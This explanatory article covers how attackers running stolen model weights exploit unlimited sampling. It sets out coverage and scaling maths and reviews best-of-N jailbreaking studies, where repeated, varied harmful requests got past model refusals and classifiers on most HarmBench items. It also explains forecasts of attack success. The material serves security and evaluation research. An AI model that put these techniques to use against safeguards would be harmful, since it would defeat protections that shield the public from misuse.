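# Unlimited sampling and search by attackers who run a stolen AI model themselves

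## What changes when an attacker runs the model on their own hardware?

Unlimited sampling, in AI security, means running an AI model as many times as one's own computers allow, with no outside party counting, charging for or reading the runs. Customers cannot do this with most leading commercial models, because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the use of it. Someone who steals a copy can, and this raises two separate concerns. The thief escapes the developer's protections, and the thief can keep trying the same task until something works.

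### Weights, tokens and chance

An attacker who steals a model steals a file containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. RAND researchers told SecurityWeek, a trade publication, that a model can have trillions of weights.

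An attacker who steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it and pays only for inference, or running the model, which costs very little by comparison. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a thousand of them make about 750 English words.

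Models produce text one token at a time, and chance enters at every step. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the sequence. The model gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software turns the scores into probabilities and then, in most uses, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text and the calculation starts again. The usual conversion, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives it, is

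P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first comes up 73% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. Low temperatures make runs alike and high ones make them differ.

Two runs of the same prompt diverge at the first token where the random draws differ, and every later draw depends on the tokens before it. The gap can widen in an agent, a program in which a model plans, uses tools, receives the results and acts again. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a small difference in tokens can become a different search query or code edit in an agent, and the two runs may end with different results. This variation makes a failed task worth retrying, since an identical run would fail again.

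### What a developer's service imposes

Businesses and programmers usually use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive replies. API access comes with four constraints, which work and fail in different ways.

One change is that the attacker no longer pays the developer's per-token price, under which a thousand attempts cost roughly a thousand times as much as one. In *Beyond Release*, a study of what people need in order to use an AI system, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note that the cost of generating text in bulk can deter malicious users.

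Another is the rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens per minute or per day. The cap usually applies to a whole customer organisation, and developers often add a monthly spending limit. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a page of its developer documentation, lists three purposes for the caps: protecting against abuse, giving all customers fair access and controlling the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service to disrupt it, not someone quietly retrying a harmful task. Anthropic's *Rate limits* ties the caps more closely to misuse, stating that new customers may start with lower ones, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Even so, much of the hindrance to attackers seems to be a by-product of managing traffic, and established customers have large quotas.

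Safeguards are the third constraint. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, which makes the refusal part of the weights. They can also run separate software on their own machines that inspects requests and replies and blocks some of them.

Finally, the attacker escapes monitoring. A developer that hosts the model can authenticate users, inspect their traffic and, as Solaiman and colleagues write, block them at any time. Closing an account ends the attempts, while a rate limit only slows a persistent attacker. Repeated attempts are probably also easier to detect, since hundreds of requests for the same forbidden thing stand out more than one.

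### What a holder of the weights escapes

The rate limit, the filters and the monitoring all run on the developer's servers, so an attacker who runs a stolen model on their own hardware avoids them. The model keeps its trained refusals, but these offer little protection because whoever holds the weights can train it further. Solaiman and colleagues observe that people who host a model themselves can do this without restriction. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind the RAND work, said in an interview that further training can remove the built-in guardrails, which leaves almost nothing to stop someone with the weights from abusing the model (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

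RAND names only two other things that an attacker with stolen weights needs to run the model: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and an attacker might work it out from the weights themselves.

An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware pays to set up and operate the system instead of paying per token. They must buy or rent processors, power and cool them, and find people who can keep the system running. For a large model, the processors alone can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of this spending comes before the first attempt or accrues by the hour. Once a machine is running, another attempt uses some electricity and a share of the machine's time. An attacker with idle processors therefore has much less financial reason to stop than an API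 customer deciding whether to pay for a five-hundredth attempt. "Unlimited" here means only that the attacker has little financial reason to stop and that nobody else sets a limit. The hardware still limits how many attempts they can make.

Some motives for stealing weights don't depend on running the model without limits. A rival developer might want to skip the cost of training, or to study the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the technical innovations behind them. A thief might sell the copy to a government, publish it out of conviction, or want early use of an unreleased model. Selling public access looks less promising, because the original developer can usually run the model more cheaply. A spy who wants to learn how the model works needs few runs. Unlimited use matters most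 to someone who wants the model to find a flaw in well-defended software, because that may take thousands of runs.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Ways of counting success

Researchers measure repetition in attempts. An attempt, or sample, is one independent run of a model on a task, and it can be long. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) asked models to fix real software bugs and counted the whole back-and-forth between a model and its programming tools as one attempt.

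Their main measure is coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Programmers call the same quantity pass@k. On the software bugs, coverage for one openly available model rose from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. To estimate it without rerunning the experiment for every k, Brown and colleagues make N attempts at each task, count the number c that succeed, and compute

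1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the N are all failures. If 2 attempts in 10 succeed, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Averaging over all tasks gives coverage.

Coverage counts a success even if nobody could tell it apart from the failures, so it is an upper bound on what an attacker can use. It is also uninformative when attempts are unlimited because, as Brown and colleagues remark, a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve everything with infinite attempts. Hydari and Iqbal note that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token passages. Repetition therefore helps an attacker only where the model is already likely enough to produce a right answer in a feasible number of attempts.

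The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because researchers report the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. The result therefore depends heavily on how many tries each goal gets. They examine a published comparison in which one way of defeating a model's refusals scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing. Below, attack success rate means the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts gets a harmful answer.

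Attack success rate uses the same arithmetic as coverage, but coverage measures what a model can do, while attack success rate, as most studies use it, measures whether the safeguards fail. A thief who has trained the refusals out of a model has little further need to make repeated attempts to get past them, but may still need repeated attempts for tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

The phrase "best-of-N" causes a similar confusion because it has two meanings. In the older one, best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers to one prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the user keeps the top one. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), a larger N raises the expected score but takes more computation. The method leaves the model unchanged, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related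 techniques. The other meaning comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which uses the phrase for repeating varied forms of a refused request until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts reach a preset limit. This process doesn't compare answers to find the best one, and it aims to defeat a refusal rather than improve an answer.

### Openly released models as a stand-in

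Researchers cannot observe how thieves use stolen models, so much of the evidence on repeated attempts comes from open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, have released large models this way. Anyone with the hardware can run these models without a quota, retrain them, and leave no trace with the developer, which puts them in nearly the same position as a thief.

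Experiments with open models probably understate what a well-funded thief could do with a stolen one, for three reasons. The biggest difference is capability. The best open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months, and a thief who takes a great risk will presumably go after something better than what is free to download. The training data may also differ. A developer who intends to publish a model's weights can leave dangerous material out of the data, while one who expects to keep them private may rely more on filters and monitoring, which don't protect a stolen copy. Finally, Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per software bug to save money, and a government could afford more.

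In some ways, a stolen model is harder to use than an openly released one. An open release comes with documentation and software for running it, and a community of users improves both. A thief may have only the model file and cannot easily ask for help. Experiments with open models show what is possible in a laboratory but reveal little about how often criminals do it, because misuse of a self-hosted model is as hard to observe when the weights are public as when they are stolen.

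### How much comes from the attempts alone?

Stealing a model removes both its safeguards and the limits on its use, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which loss caused the harm. The two effects can be separated by comparing three people with the same harmful aim. The first is an ordinary API customer who faces refusals, filters, quotas and monitoring. The second uses the same API under the same quotas and prices, but without safeguards or monitoring. The third has the weights and a room full of processors. The second person's advantage over the first is the value of escaping the safeguards. The third person's advantage over the second is the value of extra attempts, which is the quantity of interest here.

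That second step could be large if the odds of success keep climbing well past the number of attempts a quota permits. It could be close to zero if the odds level off early or if the attacker cannot recognise a success among the failures. It could even be negative, since a thief with modest hardware may manage fewer attempts per day than a paying customer with a generous quota.

Monitoring makes it harder to separate the gain from removing safeguards from the gain from repeated attempts. An attacker who uses the model through the developer's service may be noticed and have their account closed before they run out of money or reach their quota. In that case, removing monitoring also allows more attempts, so some of the gain attributed to removing safeguards comes from repetition.

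## How do the odds of success grow with the number of attempts?

For a single task, a short formula gives the answer. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of a thousand on average, so that each attempt fails with probability 0.999. If the attempts are independent, the chance that N of them all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself N times. For any per-attempt success probability p, the chance of at least one success is therefore

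1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts and a 95% chance in about 3,000. When p is small, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
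| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The chance of total failure shrinks exponentially. At p = 0.001, every further 693 attempts halve it, however many the attacker has already made.

A much larger supply of attempts makes little difference on many tasks. Compare an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts with one who can make 100,000. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, both will almost certainly succeed. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, both will almost certainly fail, with overall chances of success of 0.01% and 1%. The extra attempts matter most between these extremes. At 1 in 10,000, the first attacker has about a 10% chance of success, while the second is almost certain to succeed. The benefit of a hundredfold increase therefore depends on how many of the attacker's tasks fall in this middle range.

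### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Researchers rarely know p for a task in advance, so they measure coverage over a set of tasks. Putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates coverage when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10%, so the formula gives 95% coverage after 29 attempts. The true figure is just under 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the formula, when used with an average, gives an upper limit on coverage. The gap between this limit and true coverage grows as success rates differ more between tasks.

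In tests of current models, retrying raises success rates much less than it would if every task were equally hard. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on long programming jobs in which they must keep building on their own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of the tasks per attempt and 31.9% within four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 56% within four. Gemini 4 Argon solved only 10.1% per attempt but 27.5% within four. Claude Fable 5.1 rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%, because it mostly solved the same tasks each time.

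*ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, shows the same pattern across 59 pairings of a model with the agent software that runs it. On average, agents succeeded on 44.4% of tasks when given one attempt, and at least once on 61.2% of tasks when given three. They succeeded all three times on 28.2% of tasks, compared with about 9% if every attempt at every task had an independent 44.4% chance of success.

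Retrying helps on tasks that a model solves in some attempts but not others. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested agents on repairing 250 security flaws, with four attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra repaired 138 flaws in every attempt and another 44 in only some, so it repaired 72.8% at least once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a single-attempt score 6.6 points lower, but it had mixed results on 92 flaws and repaired slightly more at least once, at 73.6%. Ranking models by single-attempt score can therefore give a misleading picture of what an attacker could do with many attempts.

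Four attempts are too few to show the shape of the curve. A simple case shows what to expect. Let p take every value between 0 and 1 equally often across the tasks. The average failure rate after N attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

One attempt per task leaves half the tasks unsolved, 9 attempts leave a tenth, and 99 leave a hundredth. If every task instead had a success probability of p = 0.5 per attempt, 7 attempts would leave less than a hundredth unsolved. The average failure rate in the mixed set falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, a power law, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially.

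This happens because the easy tasks are solved early. After N attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have a p below about 1/N, and when the values of p are evenly spread, about one task in N is that hard. Halving the unsolved share of the mixed set therefore means doubling the total number of attempts, whereas halving the chance of failure on a single task takes a fixed number of further attempts.

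### Ten thousand attempts per task

Brown and colleagues followed the curve much further than four attempts, though with models that are now old. They used five sets of tasks:

- GSM8K, school-level word problems in mathematics
- MATH, harder problems of the same kind
- MiniF2F-MATH, problems written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof
- CodeContests, problems from programming competitions
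- SWE-bench Lite, the real software bugs described earlier

They made 10,000 attempts at each task in the first four sets and 250 at each software bug.

Coverage rose on all five. On the software bugs, the 56% already mentioned was higher than the best single-attempt result of any system at the time, 43%. Small models made some of the largest relative gains. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming competitions, and Pythia-160M, with only 160 million weights, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

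The MATH figure probably includes lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer, and many answers in MATH are short numbers that a model could hit by chance in 10,000 attempts. For the easier GSM8K problems, they read 105 solutions that reached the correct answer and found sound reasoning in over 90%, but a much more capable model had written those solutions.

None of the Pythia models, from the smallest to one with 12 billion weights, solved any of the programming competition problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Repeated attempts had greatly extended a weak ability in mathematics, but they did not help with programming, where the ability was missing or too weak to detect.

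Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves roughly fit a formula that one can write as

−log(coverage) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and set of tasks. Near full coverage, −log(coverage) almost equals the share of tasks still unsolved, so the formula then describes failures falling as a power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives fitted constants for the Pythia models on MATH. For the largest model, a is 4.113 and b is 0.370, which gives coverage of about 1.6% after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 87% after 10,000. For Pythia-160M, the formula gives 0.14% after one attempt and 61% after 10,000, while the measured values are 0.27% and 57%. The formula captures the general shape, but it can be wrong by a factor of two at the low end. Brown and colleagues describe it as less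 exact than the laws that relate a model's performance to its training. They point to one clear misfit, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on the Lean problems.

The curves for models from one family also seem to have about the same slope when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, though they start at different places. Raising coverage from one given level to another therefore takes about the same multiple of attempts for a weak model as for a strong one, but the weak model needs far more attempts to reach the starting level.

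### Why a power law appears

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to explain why the chance that every attempt fails fell much more slowly when averaged over tasks than the exponential decline expected on any one task. They re-examined the data for 128 MATH problems and for 159 harmful requests put to several companies' models. On each individual task, the chance did fall exponentially, because fresh runs of the same prompt are independent draws with the same odds. The slow average therefore had to come from how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between tasks.

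Their explanation is a heavy tail of very hard tasks. Each of these will also yield exponentially fast, but at a rate so low that thousands of attempts barely affect it. As the easier tasks drop out, the hard ones make up more and more of the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved exactly how many hard tasks it takes to produce a power law. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of tasks, meaning how thickly they cluster around each value of p, is

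C × p^(b − 1)

Then for large N

−log(coverage) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which gives a fixed number once b is known. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law with exponent b implies a density of this form near zero. The evenly spread case has a flat density, so b = 1. A smaller b means that more tasks are crowded close to zero.

The exponent b determines how much extra attempts help once coverage is high. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That is twice as many when b = 1, about 6.5 times as many for the largest Pythia model (b = 0.370), and about 36 times as many for the smallest (b = 0.194). An attacker who makes 100 times as many attempts would cut the unsolved share by a factor of 100 when b = 1, but only by a factor of about 5.5 with the largest Pythia model and 2.4 with the smallest.

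Average failure drops exponentially, rather than as a power law, if every task has the same p or if p never falls below some minimum. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the theorem to cover both possibilities, with failure falling faster than any power law when the density of tasks vanishes fast enough near p = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this faster decline when they tested one small Llama model's refusals. Every harmful request in the test got through within 10,000 attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases to slow the decline.

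Schaeffer and colleagues guess at two reasons why so many published curves follow power laws. Test designers choose problems of widely varying difficulty, and researchers are more likely to report a tidy pattern when they find one. Neither reason applies to the tasks an attacker cares about, so an exponent measured on school mathematics is weak evidence about, say, the search for flaws in a particular company's software.

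### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

Ten thousand attempts at every task are expensive, so developers and regulators would like to forecast the curve from far fewer. The obvious method is to plot the first part of the curve on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a cheaper method based on their theorem. It has three steps:

1. Make a moderate number of attempts at each task and count the successes.
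2. Find a distribution of p across tasks that would plausibly produce those counts.
3. Calculate from that distribution what coverage would be at any N.

Tasks with no successes are the main obstacle. If a model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, p could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. For these tasks, the method therefore uses only their number, and it favours distributions that put about that share of tasks below the limit of measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true exponent. Its relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's. The straight-line method would have needed about 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to be as accurate.

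*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, later identified faults in both methods. The straight-line method treats coverage at 10 attempts and at 20 as separate evidence, although both figures come from the same runs, and it assumes that the two are equally precise. A more basic problem is that the line is fitted to the early part of the curve, while the power law may appear only at large N, where the hardest tasks dominate. Some of the fitted lines forecast coverage above 100%, which is impossible. The 2025 method of Schaeffer and colleagues gave forecasts that were too low at large N, because it sorted tasks into bins that gave too much weight to the hardest ones.

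Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the success counts. They also spend more of the available attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes, because easy tasks account for almost none of the failures when N is large. On earlier data from mathematics, programming and harmful requests, their forecasts were closer to the true coverage than those of either older method. But their data could not resolve success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, and they note that leading developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

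An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024), fitted the curves of Brown and colleagues well in two different ways, which raises doubt about what the average curve can reveal. One version lets difficulty vary between tasks, with an exponent of about 0.35. The other assumes that tasks are equally hard but that successive attempts increasingly duplicate one another. With one plausible setting, 100 attempts would count as only about 19 independent ones.

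Which explanation is right matters to an attacker with a single target. If tasks differ in difficulty, the chance of failing on that target keeps falling exponentially with more attempts, whereas if attempts duplicate one another, returns diminish on every task. The task-by-task data favour the first explanation for fresh runs of a fixed prompt, and Levi presents the second only as an effective description.

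Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved a more general limit on forecasting. If a tester makes n attempts at each task, the results determine the average coverage for up to n attempts. Different distributions of task difficulty generally fit those results equally well but give different forecasts beyond n attempts. Only more attempts per task can remove this ambiguity, which remains even with an unlimited number of tasks.

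They showed how large the ambiguity can be, using the 10,000-attempt data that Brown and colleagues had released. In the worst of four cases, a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model on MATH, about 3.1% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. A tester with only 16 attempts per problem could only have narrowed that share to between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to 3.08–3.19%.

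Forecasts based on beta distributions can also mislead. On GSM8K, one such forecast predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while Singh and Singh's estimate from the full data was about 0.2%. Almost all of that 0.2% came from one problem with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, an outlier that the smooth curve did not account for. A developer who tests a model's dangerous abilities with a handful of attempts per task may therefore know very little about what a thousand attempts would achieve.

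### Whose odds does the average describe?

Coverage is an average over a chosen set of tasks. It is a reasonable guide for an attacker who has many possible targets and would accept any of them. An attacker who needs one particular answer depends on p for that task, which is hard to estimate from a coverage curve for other tasks. If p is 1 in 50, a few hundred attempts will almost certainly be enough. If p is 1 in a billion, even a million attempts give only a 0.1% chance of success.

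The formulas also assume that every attempt starts afresh with the same odds. Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude methods in which a model reflects on its earlier failures or uses error messages to repair its code. Those methods change p from one attempt to the next and may work better than simple repetition. In attacks on a live system, p can instead fall after a failed attempt, because the failure may alert the defender or change the system.

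The published data do not always meet the condition either. For the harmful requests, the original experimenters drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped once one succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor correction that leaves their theorems intact. This way of sampling probably explains why their two methods of estimating the exponent agreed less closely on those data.

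### Very unlikely or impossible?

Enough attempts will eventually succeed if p is tiny, but no number will help if p is zero. An experiment that ends before the first success can't distinguish the two cases. After 10,000 failures in a row, a p as high as 3 in 10,000 remains statistically plausible, and at that rate another 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. In the data that Singh and Singh reanalysed, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model never solved 87 of 140 programming-competition problems in 10,000 attempts each. It might solve some of those in 100,000 attempts, but there may be others it would never solve.

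The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5, a leading model at the time, 32 times on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). One run solved 29% of the problems on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. Successive doublings of the number of runs added 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI then picked ten unsolved problems at random and tried each 100 more times without success.

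From this, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however many times it ran, but accepted that very slow growth could continue indefinitely. Its own example shows why the extra runs could not establish which would happen. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and it takes 709 runs to have an even chance of solving the problem at least once. With 132 runs, the model would fail to solve such a problem about 88% of the time.

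Even when p is truly zero, it is zero only for a particular model in a particular set-up. As Singh and Singh stress, p changes with the prompt, the limits on each attempt and the method of scoring. GPT-5's single-run score on FrontierMath was 25% with Epoch AI's usual token budget and 29% with ten times that budget, though chance may explain part of the difference. Tools can matter more than the token budget. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch AI's collection had solved in any run.

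A better model can also solve problems that a weaker model has not solved in repeated attempts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro later solved about half of the same problems, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs. But repeated attempts can sometimes make up for using a weaker model. On a harder group of FrontierMath problems, ten runs of the standard GPT-5.4 together solved 38%, the same share as the Pro version.

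Training that rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check can raise the success rate of single attempts while lowering coverage at 256 attempts, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). The trained model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but loses some of its rare successes.

Using several different models can solve more tasks than running one repeatedly. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 198 of the 250 security flaws at least once in four attempts, the most of any single agent. Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon repaired another 28 that it had failed to repair in all four, bringing the total to 226. A thief who also has access to other models could therefore succeed at tasks where more runs of the stolen one would not.

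## Does repetition wear down a model's refusals?

Repeated attempts got past the refusals of the leading models of 2024 on most of the harmful requests researchers tried. Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse, and tried each up to 10,000 times, varying the request's form every time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked each one once in plain form. Within 10,000 attempts, it gave a harmful answer to 78% of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so for 89%.

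After 100 attempts, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded on 41% of requests. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the requests that ever succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22–30% on Google's Gemini models. A run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and was enough to succeed on half the requests.

Each attempt opened a new conversation, so the model had no record of its earlier refusals and was no more likely to produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt than on the first. Repetition helped the attackers only by giving them more chances to get one at random. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time.

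Varying the request also raised the success rate. Over 500 attempts, varied requests succeeded 68% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% on GPT-4o. The reported improvements over sending the identical request 500 times imply success rates of about 19% and 3% for plain repetition. Variation gives the attacker a range of values of p, some much higher than the value for the plain request.

Hughes and colleagues read every answer their automatic judge flagged and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. They describe most of the successes as comprehensive, but nobody tested whether the information worked.

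### Newer models and added filters

GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025, did no better at refusing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the same 159 requests and the same kind of variation. Within 1,000 attempts, 89% or 93% of the requests succeeded, depending on which of two automatic judges scored them.

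Those figures are for a model's trained refusals. Commercial services often add filters that use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional filter on Gemini, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. They also tested some strengthened systems, including a small Llama model with a published defence called circuit breaking. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to that model, compared with 94% for a similar model without the defence.

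*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of classifiers on small open models. One classifier blocked 95.6% of single attempts but failed on 10 of 100 requests when the attacker had 100 attempts at each. A developer who reports only the share of attempts blocked will therefore overstate the protection against someone who keeps trying.

These results don't carry over directly to the largest commercial models of 2026, because their developers can afford stronger classifiers and can check answers as well as requests. The developers may also notice a customer who keeps triggering the filters and close the account long before the ten-thousandth attempt. These defenses don't protect a stolen model, because attackers who run it themselves can leave out the classifiers and have no account to close.

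### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to attack success rates over the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the rates after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

Feng and colleagues need only about 100 attempts per request. Like the forecasting method of Kazdan and colleagues, theirs assumes that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, with a density proportional to

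p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

A small α means that many requests crowd close to p = 0, where the model almost always refuses. Averaging the chance of N straight failures over this distribution gives

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The approximation on the right is a power law with exponent α, the same result that a heavy tail of hard tasks produces for coverage.

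The constant in front of N^(−α) depends on β and is awkward to estimate, but a measured success rate makes it unnecessary. If n is the number of attempts in the test and N the number in the forecast, dividing one power law by the other cancels the constant and leaves

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

where ASR is the attack success rate. The procedure is to make n attempts at each request, find the α and β that best explain the number of successes on each, and then extend the curve from the measured point.

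Suppose that 60% of requests get through within 100 attempts and that α is 0.4. The forecast for 10,000 attempts starts from the 40% of requests still holding out. The ratio n/N is 0.01, and 0.01 to the power 0.4 is about 0.158. Multiplying the two leaves 6.3% of requests unbroken, so about 94% get through. The result depends heavily on α:

| α | Measured at 100 attempts | Forecast at 1,000 | Forecast at 10,000 | Forecast at 1,000,000 |
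|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 75% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 90% | 97% | 99.8% |

When α is 0.2, an attacker needs a million attempts per request to match the success rate of 10,000 attempts when α is 0.4. Under the paper's formula, a small α makes risk grow slowly, though one passage in the paper states the opposite.

Feng and colleagues tested the beta method on combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, and the average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. On GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the true success rate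 of one attack was 92.6%. The simple method predicted 77.2% and the beta method 89.4%.

The test also showed that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

The test covered a tenfold extension, but the worked example covers a hundredfold one and the last column of the table a ten-thousandfold one. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β are specific to the set of requests, the attack and the model, so changing any of these can change the forecast.

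### Is it really a power law?

Two later papers dispute whether the curve keeps following a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found one when they repeated requests without an attack or with a weak one. Under stronger attacks on weaker models, the share of requests still holding out fell much faster. They describe this share after k attempts as

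C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where C, ν and μ are constants. If μ is zero, only the power law remains. If μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually takes over. With μ = 0.001, that factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts and 0.37 after 1,000, but only 0.00005 after 10,000.

The constant μ reflects how safe the safest requests are. When it is zero, some requests come arbitrarily close to certain refusal, and these form the slow tail of the power law. When it is above zero, even the hardest request has a minimum chance of getting through on each attempt. Halder and colleagues argue that a strong attack creates this minimum by pushing the model toward harmful answers on every request. In their tests, a 3-billion-weight Llama model showed the faster decline, while a much stronger OpenAI model under attack stayed close to a power law. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large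 Language Models*, the behaviour was broadly consistent in models from 3 billion to 70 billion weights.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disagrees with both descriptions. He made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two of Alibaba's small Qwen models. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at hundreds of attempts, whereas it would have stayed fixed if the curve were a power law. Doubling the number of attempts succeeds on about 7% of the requests that have not yet succeeded when the exponent is 0.1, and on three quarters of them when it is 2.

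Biroli's explanation is that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Such a curve includes very hard requests, but they become rarer faster than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps rising slowly as attempts accumulate. He fitted this model to at most 100 varied forms of each request and used it to predict results at 10,000. Its estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for Feng and colleagues' method.

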